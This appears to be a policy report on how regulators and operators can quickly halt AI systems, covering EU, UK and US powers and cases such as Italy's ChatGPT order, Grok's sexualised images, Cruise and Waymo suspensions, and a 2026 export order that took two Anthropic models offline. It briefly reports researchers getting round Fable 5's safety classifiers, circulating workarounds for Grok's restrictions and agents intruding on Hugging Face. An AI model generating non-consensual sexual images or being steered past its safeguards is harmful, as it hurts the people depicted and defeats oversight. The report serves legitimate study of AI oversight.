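| UK Online Safety Act, interim orders | Court, at Ofcom's request | A likely breach, and harm too serious to wait | None | Yes |
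| GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | Data protection authority | A breach of data protection law, or good grounds to suspect one | None | Usually not |
| GDPR, Article 66 | Any national authority concerned | Exceptional circumstances and an urgent need to protect people's rights | Three months at most, in its own country | Usually not |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | The platform | A valid request from the person shown | 48 hours | No |

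The Commission's power looks the simplest. It applies once the Commission has opened proceedings against a very large platform or search engine, under Article 70 as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88) — Implementation, cooperation, penalties and enforcement*. The Commission needs only a "prima facie" finding, meaning that a breach seems likely on a first look at the evidence. The article has no exhaustive list of measures, so the Commission could presumably order the network to switch off its assistant. According to *Recital 142* of the DSA, the power exists because some developments would be very difficult to reverse by the end of an investigation.

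The damage must threaten "recipients of the service", meaning the platform's users. This requirement can exclude victims of image abuse, since a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads may not have an account. It probably wouldn't prevent an order in a large incident, where many victims will be users.

Each EU country also has a Digital Services Coordinator, which regulates the platforms established there. Article 51, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, lets coordinators adopt interim measures or ask a national court for them. In Ireland, where many large platforms have their EU base, the coordinator can order these measures itself, according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*. But only the Commission can enforce the extra duties on very large platforms, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, so it would normally be the one to act against the painkiller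 assistant.

Blocking a platform is a last resort under the DSA. Before asking a court to restrict access, the coordinator must exhaust its other powers and require the company's management to submit an action plan. For very large platforms, the Commission can ask the coordinator to begin this process under Article 82 (*Requests for access restrictions and cooperation with national courts*). The Commission must first give the parties at least 14 working days to comment, so a block would come weeks after all other measures had failed.

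In the UK, Ofcom must apply to a court for what it calls "business disruption measures". A court can require payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it, as Ofcom (2026) explained when it opened its Grok investigation. Sections 145 and 147 of the Online Safety Act allow interim versions of both kinds of order. The court must be satisfied that the order is a proportionate way to prevent significant harm to people in the UK.

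These orders bind other companies rather than the platform. The Act does not seem to let Ofcom apply for an interim order making a network switch off a single feature, so a judge would often have to choose between disrupting the whole service and waiting. This helps explain why Ofcom (2026) said in February 2026 that the law sets a "high bar" for blocking and that it was unlikely to apply for blocking orders routinely.

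### Stopping the data instead of the system

Under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a national data protection authority can temporarily or permanently limit or ban the processing of personal data. A chatbot can't operate without processing its users' messages, so a processing ban can effectively shut down the service.

A data protection authority could try to order the ambulance service to stop using its agent today, while the AI Act's high-risk rules are still on hold. The agent processes callers' health data, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so the authority could argue that a wrong priority attached to a caller is inaccurate data. The argument would be novel, though, and a data protection authority knows little about triage.

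Cross-border cases are slower because the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads the case and must cooperate with the others. In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 lets another authority bypass this procedure and impose measures at once, but only on its own territory and for no more than three months. It can then ask the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, for an urgent binding decision. The Board has two weeks to adopt one.

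Norway's authority used this urgent procedure to act quickly against Meta in 2023. In July, it banned advertising to people in Norway based on their behaviour. The Board decided more than three months later, at the end of October, that the ban should cover the whole European Economic Area.

Ireland's data protection authority usually leads in cases against large platforms, and it has sometimes asked a court for an urgent order to stop a practice. In August 2024 it applied to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. X agreed within days to suspend the practice and made the commitment permanent in September, so the court did not rule on whether the training was lawful.

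### The 48-hour rule in the United States

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a person whose intimate image is published without their consent can require a platform to remove it without a decision by a regulator or court. Once the person sends a signed request, the platform must take the image down within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act covers AI-made images as well as real ones. Platforms have had to comply since 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule.

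This is the only power in the table that a victim can trigger directly, and it has the clearest deadline. But it applies only to images already published, and the victim has to find them. A system that produces thousands of new images a day can keep running while the platform removes the old ones. The duty covers services that mainly host users' content, so it probably doesn't cover a standalone chatbot that shows an image only to the person who asked for it.

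### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It cited a recent data leak, inaccurate answers, and the lack of age checks, information for users and a legal basis for training on personal data. The order took effect immediately and needed no court approval. The Garante's president signed it alone under an urgency rule.

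- **31 March.** The Garante announced the order, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy.
- **11 April.** The Garante set out what OpenAI would have to do to have the order suspended, with a deadline of 30 April for most of it.
- **28 April.** OpenAI restored the service with clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age.

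OpenAI itself ended the service in Italy because of a binding order. This is the clearest case here of a regulator stopping a chatbot, and it took about a day.

The order worked less well on the training data. The block kept OpenAI from collecting new conversations from Italy, but the existing models had already learned from data about Italians and kept running elsewhere. The block also disrupted ordinary users. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found that the use of tools for getting round the block increased.

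The Garante could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time. An Irish subsidiary has provided ChatGPT in Europe since February 2024, so Ireland's authority would now lead. To issue its own order, the Garante would have to use Article 66, and the order would lapse after three months unless the Board or the Irish authority took over.

The power also depends on the company's willingness to obey. In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, after the companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. OpenAI had subscribers in Italy and a reputation to protect in Europe, which gave the Garante much more leverage over it.

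### The Commission and TikTok Lite, 2024

In April 2024 TikTok launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. Users earned points for tasks such as watching videos and liking posts, and could exchange the points for shopping vouchers. The Commission worried that this would be addictive, especially for children.

- **17 April.** The Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment of the app. TikTok missed the deadline.
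- **22 April.** The Commission opened proceedings and said that it intended to suspend the rewards programme across the EU under its interim powers. TikTok had two days to respond.
- **24 April.** TikTok suspended the programme voluntarily.
- **5 August.** The Commission made binding TikTok's commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU for good, and closed the case.

The credible threat of an interim order was enough to make TikTok stop the programme within a week, so the Commission never had to adopt the order. A full investigation might have taken years. The Commission's first decision that a platform had broken the DSA, against X, came two years after it opened that case.

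However, this was an easy case. The programme was new and ran in only two countries, and TikTok could switch it off without affecting its main app. The suspected breach was also simple to establish, because it depended only on whether TikTok had a risk assessment.

### Grok's sexualised images, from December 2025

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly from its own X account. The research group AI Forensics examined images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children. Vergnolle (2026) treats that figure as a minimum in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

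| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain itself |
| 8 January | The Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X limits image requests to the Grok account to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X |
| 14–15 January | X says that it has stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of real people |
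| Mid-January | The Philippines blocks Grok |
| 21 January – 1 February | The three countries restore access, one after another |
| 26 January | The Commission opens formal proceedings against X |
| 3 February | Ofcom says that it cannot investigate the making of illegal images by the standalone Grok service |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation to X's duties on illegal content |
| 2 December | The AI Act's ban on AI tools for making such images takes effect |

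Indonesia and Malaysia were the quickest to impose blocks. Malaysia's regulator had sent notices to the companies and found their replies inadequate, because the companies relied mainly on users to report bad images. The three Asian blocks lasted between several days and about three weeks, and each country lifted its block after the companies promised safeguards. Users can easily avoid such a block with a virtual private network (VPN), and it does not stop people in other countries from editing photographs of the blocking country's residents.

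Ofcom opened a formal investigation a week after first contact, but the Online Safety Act limited what it could investigate. Ofcom explained in February that the Act covers images users share with each other, but generally not images a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. The exception is pornography, which a service must put behind an age check. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for letting the images spread, but not xAI for letting the standalone Grok service create them.

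Ofcom also didn't go to court. In early 2026, its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* confirmed that it had issued no contravention notice to X or xAI. The case was still open in October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, the regulator identified some accounts without age verification that could reach pornography on X. As with TikTok Lite, pressure brought a change before any formal decision. X fixed the problem as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without making a finding.

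The Commission had the best legal tool but made the least use of it. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission is investigating, among other things, whether X submitted a risk assessment before adding Grok features that significantly changed the platform's risks. Vergnolle reports that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The failure to assess Grok looks much like the missing assessment in the TikTok Lite case, and the harm was far worse. Yet the Commission did not open proceedings until 26 January, and there is no sign that it ordered an interim measure.

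In partial defence of the Commission, X had announced its restrictions about eleven days earlier, which made urgency harder to show. The Commission also said it could still impose interim measures if X didn't make meaningful changes. But it could have opened the case in the first week of January, when the images were multiplying. Vergnolle also points to intense pressure from the US administration to scale back DSA enforcement, though it is hard to tell how much this influenced the timing.

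Interim measures under the DSA seem to be rare. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) lists investigations, preliminary findings, fines, new designations and compliance plans, but no interim orders. The Commission apparently has not used one to protect the people in Grok's images. It has been more willing to issue interim orders under competition law. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp on the earlier terms for up to three years while it investigates.

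X itself reduced the harm by restricting its own product. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X promised to stop Grok "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal, after criticism from the UK government and campaigners. By then two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation, so we can't credit any one authority with the change.

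The restrictions did not end the harm completely either. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports Reuters' finding that Grok still generated sexualised images, even when users said the people shown had not consented. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that instructions for getting round the restrictions were circulating openly.

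As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor Ofcom has decided whether X broke the law. The EU's new ban on sexualised AI deepfakes (Euronews, *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect*, 2026) gives regulators another option. Because the same corporate group makes Grok's model and runs X, the AI Office should be the authority in charge of Grok under the AI Act. It could then use its power to have Grok disabled, including in the standalone service.

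Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best answer when regulators have not vigorously enforced the existing ones. That is a fair criticism of the Commission, which could have acted under the DSA in January. It applies less well to the standalone service, because platform law covers a chatbot poorly when nobody shares its output, and the ban fills that gap.

### How the EU's crisis mechanism works

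The DSA's crisis mechanism is in Article 36, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA*. It works as follows:

1. An extraordinary event seriously threatens public health or public security across the EU or in a large part of it.
2. The European Board for Digital Services, which consists of the national coordinators, recommends action. It votes by simple majority.
3. The Commission may then adopt a decision addressed to one or more very large platforms or search engines. The required actions must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the Commission must publish the decision.
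4. Each platform assesses whether its service contributes significantly to the threat, or is likely to. It then chooses measures to limit that contribution and reports to the Commission.
5. The Commission monitors the measures and reports to the Board at least once a month. If it finds them ineffective, it can consult the Board and require the platform to review them.
6. The actions last for three months at most. On the Board's recommendation, the Commission may extend them by up to three more.

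In step 4 the platform chooses the measures, and it keeps that choice even after a review. Under Article 36, the Commission can require a platform to act against false cures, but it cannot order the platform to switch off its AI assistant. It can make a platform stop only those crisis measures that are no longer needed.

DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* predicts that the Commission will have more influence in practice than this suggests, through its monitoring and its talks with platforms. That is plausible, since the Commission can also open an ordinary case against a platform that refuses to cooperate. If so, the most important discussions may take place in private.

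Article 48 covers voluntary crisis protocols, which platforms agree on in advance. The Board may recommend that the Commission start drafting one, and the Commission then encourages platforms to help write, test and apply it. A protocol might commit platforms to display official information prominently, name a crisis contact (possibly the head of compliance), or put more staff on complaints. The Commission can ask for changes to a protocol but cannot impose them. But if a very large platform signs up and then ignores its commitments, its auditors must examine this, and the Commission may count it against the platform when judging how well it reduces its risks.

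An interim measure would suit the painkiller assistant better than either article, because the danger comes from the network's own product. Article 36 would be more useful if, during a severe flood, people used a small company's AI tool to make fake evacuation orders and spread them on five large networks. The DSA's crisis powers wouldn't cover the tool, but they could make all five networks deal with the fakes at once.

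The Commission does not appear to have ever used Article 36. It would have to publish any decision, so a secret use is unlikely. Pingen reports that on 12 November 2025, as part of the European Democracy Shield, the Commission announced that it was also preparing a "DSA incidents and crisis protocol" to help authorities coordinate when someone manipulates information on a large scale or across borders. Two weeks later a commissioner said work with the Board was still under way, and it is unclear whether the protocol is finished. Judging by its stated purpose, it will be about disinformation and will add little when an AI system simply malfunctions.

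### The UK's special-circumstances directions

The UK's closest equivalent is section 175 of the Online Safety Act. It applies when the Secretary of State has reasonable grounds to believe that there is a threat to public health or safety, or to national security. The Secretary of State can then direct Ofcom to prioritise certain aims in its media literacy work, which means helping the public to use and judge online information. The Secretary of State can also direct Ofcom to require online services to publish a statement of what they are doing about the threat.

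Like Article 36, this power needs no breach, but it is considerably weaker because a network could comply by publishing a statement that it was doing very little. Ofcom has sought more practical measures. In June 2025 it proposed that some services should prepare their own crisis plans and keep a channel open to the police during a crisis.

### Too much power, or too little?

Early critics of Article 36 objected that it gave the Commission too much power. Negotiators added the crisis mechanism late in the talks on the DSA, in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. EU governments had just used sanctions to ban the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik and to require platforms to block their content, without any crisis mechanism in platform law.

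In April 2022 a coalition of civil-society groups objected to the draft. EDRi's *Public statement on new crisis response mechanism* (2022) argued that the draft would let the Commission "unilaterally declare an EU-wide state of emergency". The groups said that the definition of a crisis was vague and that the measures had no time limit. They wanted the European Parliament to review any crisis measures and an independent court to regularly assess whether they were still needed. They also argued that platforms can usually spot an emerging crisis and respond to it under their own terms of service.

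The final text addressed some of these points. The Commission now needs the Board's recommendation, the measures expire, and the Commission must publish its decision and report to the Parliament. But the Parliament has no vote, and no court has to approve the measures in advance. The definition of a crisis is still a single sentence. DSA Observatory notes that the examples in the preamble include "emerging conflicts", and worries that the mechanism could stop being exceptional in a time of overlapping crises.

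The misuse the groups feared hasn't happened so far, and because platforms choose the measures, it is harder for the Commission to censor content directly. But the power hasn't been used, so there is little evidence of how a future Commission would use it, and the groups were right that emergency powers often outlast the emergency.

Others complain that the DSA is too slow. In *The DSA Alone Won't Save Democracy*, Alvarado Rincón studied how authorities protected Germany's February 2025 election. She concluded that cases against very large platforms often take a long time and are unlikely to resolve an incident quickly, for example before an election. She quotes Klaus Müller, the head of Germany's DSA coordinator, who said that under the DSA "authorities cannot act ahead of time".

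Müller's statement is too strong. Article 70 requires only a risk of serious damage, and Article 36 expressly covers measures to prevent a platform from contributing to a threat. The Commission threatened to suspend TikTok's rewards programme before anyone had shown that it had harmed children. But he accurately describes how regulators have mostly behaved, and regulators who believe the law forbids them to act early will wait.

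Romania's 2024 presidential election shows the risk of acting slowly. After claims that foreign actors had used TikTok to promote one candidate, the head of Romania's coordinator called for TikTok's suspension in the country, and the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its data. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election, a ruling that was far more drastic than any platform measure and remains controversial. The Commission opened its case against TikTok eleven days later.

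Short deadlines followed by prompt court review could answer both complaints. Article 36 sets no deadline for the Board to make its recommendation or for the Commission to act on it, and a limit of a day or two for each would make the mechanism faster. A court could then review the decision within a week or two, with the measures already in force. Even a faster decision would leave each platform to choose what to do about its own AI assistant.

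## Driverless vehicles: officials who can stop AI in operation

A platform facing a crisis measure chooses its own response, but a robotaxi company in California has less say. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, a sister company of Google, from running driverless cars on its freeways, six days after three of the cars drove into a closed stretch of freeway. The DMV did not need a court's approval. Of the orders described so far, only Italy's order against ChatGPT worked as directly.

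The DMV could do this because nobody may run driverless cars on California's public roads without its permit. It also knew who operated the cars, and the operator could instruct the whole fleet at once. The danger was also easy to see, and a passing driver filmed one of the cars trying to get past the police.

### Who can restrict a permit

The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and deployment, which includes commercial service. The California Public Utilities Commission also regulates robotaxis as a passenger service. In August 2026, CPUC (2026) ruled on Waymo's updated passenger safety plan after the DMV had approved a larger service area. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes the two agencies' jurisdiction as overlapping.

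Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), cars run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, were blocking emergency crews and freezing at intersections in August 2023. The DMV did not want to remove the whole fleet, so it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut.

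California's new rules let the DMV restrict a company's operations by area, type of road, weather, hours or fleet size, or require a person in the car. For most problems, it must first give 15 days' written notice for a testing permit and 30 days' for a deployment permit. It can skip the notice if it finds an "imminent hazard". California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue "before an investigation of the risk can be completed". The DMV can therefore act on incomplete evidence, whereas the EU's ordinary procedure for AI systems begins with an evaluation.

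California's DMV must act immediately if a company's testing poses an imminent hazard. Oddly, it can choose whether to do so for deployed cars, which carry the paying public. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also allows immediate action on other grounds, including misrepresenting safety information.

A company that receives an immediate order on its deployment permit has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days. The order stays in force meanwhile. The review is prompt but not independent, because the DMV's director or a member of the department's staff hears the case.

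To get a restriction lifted, the company must submit data describing how it has fixed the problem. The DMV doesn't have to prove that the cars are still dangerous.

### What police, firefighters and dispatchers can require

Emergency workers have powers of their own under section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw, which took effect on 1 July 2026.

| Power | Who can use it | Time limit |
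|---|---|---|
| Call the company's emergency line | Police, firefighters, medics, dispatchers | 30 seconds to answer |
| Speak to a remote operator through the car | The same people, if near the car | 30 seconds to reach one |
| Use the car's override system, if it has one | Police and firefighters | None |
| Send an emergency geofencing message, which closes an area to the fleet | Police, firefighters, medics, dispatchers | Two minutes for the company to instruct its fleet |

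The remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. Moving it matters because a stationary car can also be a hazard. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road when the traffic lights failed. The DMV used to learn of such stoppages only from social media and the news, according to the Assembly's briefing, but companies must now report them.

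A geofencing message can consist of just a street address or intersection and an initial duration, which the official can extend. The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction to its cars, and the statute sets no deadline for the cars to leave. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the company may lose its permit if its cars enter or stay in the area.

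An official who wants to start sending these messages must notify the company, which then has 30 business days to explain how. A fire department that waits until a fire to give notice may therefore have to telephone instead.

Still, the law gives this power to the right people. In California, the dispatcher from the ambulance example could order every Waymo out of a street, even if she had no authority to intervene in the AI agent that ranks her own calls.

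Since July, police officers can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but they can't suspend the company's permit. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

### Cruise, October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

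The car endangered her by trying to pull over to a safer position, which is usually sensible after a collision because it clears the road. A rule that a system must come to "a safe state" is of little use if the system can't recognise one.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. California DMV (2023) gave two main reasons in its order: the car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging when it met officials the day after the crash. The DMV wrote that the video it saw ended at the first stop, that it learned of the second movement from another agency, and that it received the full video on 13 October.

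Cruise disputed this and said it had shared the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). A law firm hired by Cruise concluded later that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the whole video, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators about the crash.

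The suspension came 22 days after the crash and 11 days after the DMV received the full video, and Cruise's cars carried passengers in the meantime. So even when harm happens on a public street, a regulator may depend on the company for key evidence.

The suspension order was hard to evade. Police could impound any car that Cruise ran under the suspended permit, and requesting a hearing would not have paused the suspension. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date but still allowed Cruise to test with a safety driver. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country. It never regained its driverless permits in California, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi service.

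### Waymo, November 2026

Waymo's trouble with roadworks began in the spring.

- **18 May.** Waymo cars drove into active construction zones. The company paused freeway rides that month.
- **June.** Waymo filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. It resumed freeway service later in the year.
- **5 November.** Three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.
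- **6 November.** A Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.
- **11 November.** The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.
- **17 November.** The DMV made the order public, and news spread that Waymo had paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a DMV spokesperson said the cars posed an imminent hazard because they kept entering zones where people were working, despite earlier restrictions and corrections. The order covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

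Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). This didn't prevent the order, because the test is the likelihood of a severe injury.

Waymo's better argument is that, by its own account, its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, so a ban that sends passengers back to human drivers could lead to more injuries. But an average over millions of miles is weak evidence about the risk to a road crew behind traffic cones, and at least one attempt to fix the fault had failed. The DMV also still allowed rides on city streets. Under the pre-2026 rules, it would have had to choose between suspending the whole service and negotiating a voluntary limit.

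The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo's pause also covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Cruise did much the same in 2023. A company would find it awkward to defend in Arizona what a regulator has just called an imminent hazard in California. However, Waymo can end the pause outside California whenever it chooses, unless another authority intervenes.

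In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter reported on 18 November that Waymo was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wanted proof that the cars could reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it had given no timeline.

### Recalls that leave the cars on the road

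In US vehicle law, a recall obliges the manufacturer to remedy a safety defect. For a driverless car, the remedy is often a software update, and Waymo's June recall didn't require anyone to bring a car back. Under the EU AI Act, "recall" can mean disabling a system altogether, so a headline about an AI "recall" may describe either.

In 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the Assembly's briefing, a rounding error had made the driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV withdrew the company's permit. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, accepted corrected code as a sufficient remedy in the recall, which covered only three cars.

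A software recall is quick and spares passengers a long interruption, but an incomplete fix may not show until the next incident, as seems to have happened with Waymo. California partly addresses this by letting the DMV immediately suspend cars that have an open federal recall of their driving system. The suspension covers only the affected cars, but that could be every car in a fleet that shares the same software.

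### The Boeing 737 MAX and conditions for return

Aviation has a more developed way of deciding when a grounded machine may return to service. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the EU followed a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first said it saw no basis for a grounding. It issued its own order on 13 March, three days after the crash, when satellite data and evidence from the site pointed to similarities with the first crash. The order still allowed flights without passengers, for example to move a plane to storage.

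The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States, until the FAA lifted it in November 2020. Before each plane could carry passengers again, the FAA required airlines to install new software that compared two sensors and limited how often MCAS could act. Airlines also had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors, make a flight without passengers and give pilots new training, including time in a simulator. The EU completed its own review and cleared the plane two months later.

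An airline could work through that list one aircraft at a time. California's regulation requires only that a company describe how it has addressed the deficiencies. The DMV's demands of Waymo are more specific, but no one can test "reliably" without a numerical threshold. Laws written for AI are even less specific. Perez finds that none of the seven instruments with binding rules on stopping fully specifies when operation may resume.

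Even a detailed list covers only the faults investigators know about. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 planes for a defect unrelated to MCAS.

### Would the same approach work for a model or an agent?

| Condition | Robotaxi fleet | General-purpose model | Agent built on another firm's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permit to suspend | Yes | No general requirement in the EU or US | No general requirement in the EU or US |
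| A known operator | Yes | Yes, if the developer hosts it | Often several firms |
| Central control | Yes | Yes, unless people can download the weights | Partial |
| Visible harm | Usually | Often not | Depends on the task |
| A limit that isolates the danger | Road, area or hours | Difficult | Possible for a narrow task |
| A test for return | Possible | Only for known faults | Possible for a narrow task |

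Central control is the method of stopping driverless vehicles that applies best to other AI systems. A developer that hosts its own model can cut off every user at once, which is simpler than getting hundreds of cars off a freeway. But an AI agent may be working in several places, so stopping it in one may not stop it in the others.

An AI agent's operator is harder to identify than a driverless vehicle's. A police officer can write down a robotaxi's licence plate, but Hugging Face shut out the agents that had intruded on its systems without knowing who operated them.

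The DMV could limit Waymo's cars to city streets because a freeway has clear boundaries, which the uses of a general-purpose model lack. An engineer who maintains a program and someone planning to break into it can use identical wording to ask a model to find a flaw, so a limit on such requests would stop both.

There is also no easy test for when an AI model can return to service after being stopped. Waymo can drive its cars past a thousand construction sites and count their mistakes, but a model developer can show only that it has blocked one way around its safeguards, not that there are no others.

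The permit that general-purpose models lack is the only one of these conditions that legislators could create themselves. They would have to decide whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Requiring a permit for every general-purpose model would delay many harmless products, and suspending one could disrupt thousands of businesses at once, whereas robotaxi passengers can usually find another ride.

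The case is stronger for an agent with one dangerous job. The ambulance agent has a known supplier, a short list of customers and a task that experts can test. A permit could require its supplier to answer an emergency line within 30 seconds, as Waymo must. The agent's faults would still be harder to see than a car in a construction zone. California has begun to deal with a similar problem by requiring companies to report data such as system failures and, during testing, hard braking. A similar rule for the agent would require regular reports on how often staff had to move a call up the queue.

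## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

No US law requires a permit to release a general-purpose model. When the Trump administration wanted to take two such models offline in June 2026, it used export law, telling Anthropic that the company needed a licence before any foreign national could use them. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that night.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) to block dangerous uses. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close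 to the company said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

### From a warning to a shutdown

Times are US Eastern.

- **Thursday 11 June, evening.** Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, tells officials that its researchers have got round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also call officials that evening or the next morning.
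- **Friday 12 June, early.** Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.
- **13:00.** The government phones and gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.
- **17:21.** The Commerce Department's letter arrives.
- **About 22:00.** Users lose access to Fable.
- **26 June.** Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again.
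- **30 June.** The government lifts the controls on both models.
- **1 July.** Fable 5 returns worldwide.

The 90 minutes came from a phone call more than four hours before the letter, so they were not a deadline for complying with the order. They ran out with the models still online. Digital Today, citing Politico, gives a different account, in which officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models itself within 24 hours.

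The order took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

The order led to a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic could not carry out a narrower one. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' citizenship, it could have kept Fable running for all US citizens, including any who wanted to use it to break into computers.

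If the ambulance agent had run on Fable 5, the model would have stopped answering at about 4 a.m. on Saturday, Paris time, on the instructions of an American official whom the ambulance service had never dealt with. The agent firm could have switched to one of Anthropic's other models, which stayed online, but it would have had no time to test how the replacement ranked calls. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the order made allowances for such customers.

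### Who issued the order, and on what evidence

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. Other officials seem to have been involved in the decision. Politico reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles held an emergency meeting after Amazon's warning. But the power to impose export controls belonged to the Commerce Department.

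The government published neither the order nor its evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the national-security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible bypass. Nolan (2026) found that press reports gave Amazon's warning, fear of cyberattacks and concern about unauthorised Chinese access as reasons.

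Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable into helping with security work that its safeguards should have blocked. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays the government's case as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon possible, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

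Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that it had turned up only minor flaws that were already known, and that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to harm. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to bypasses, so applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack.

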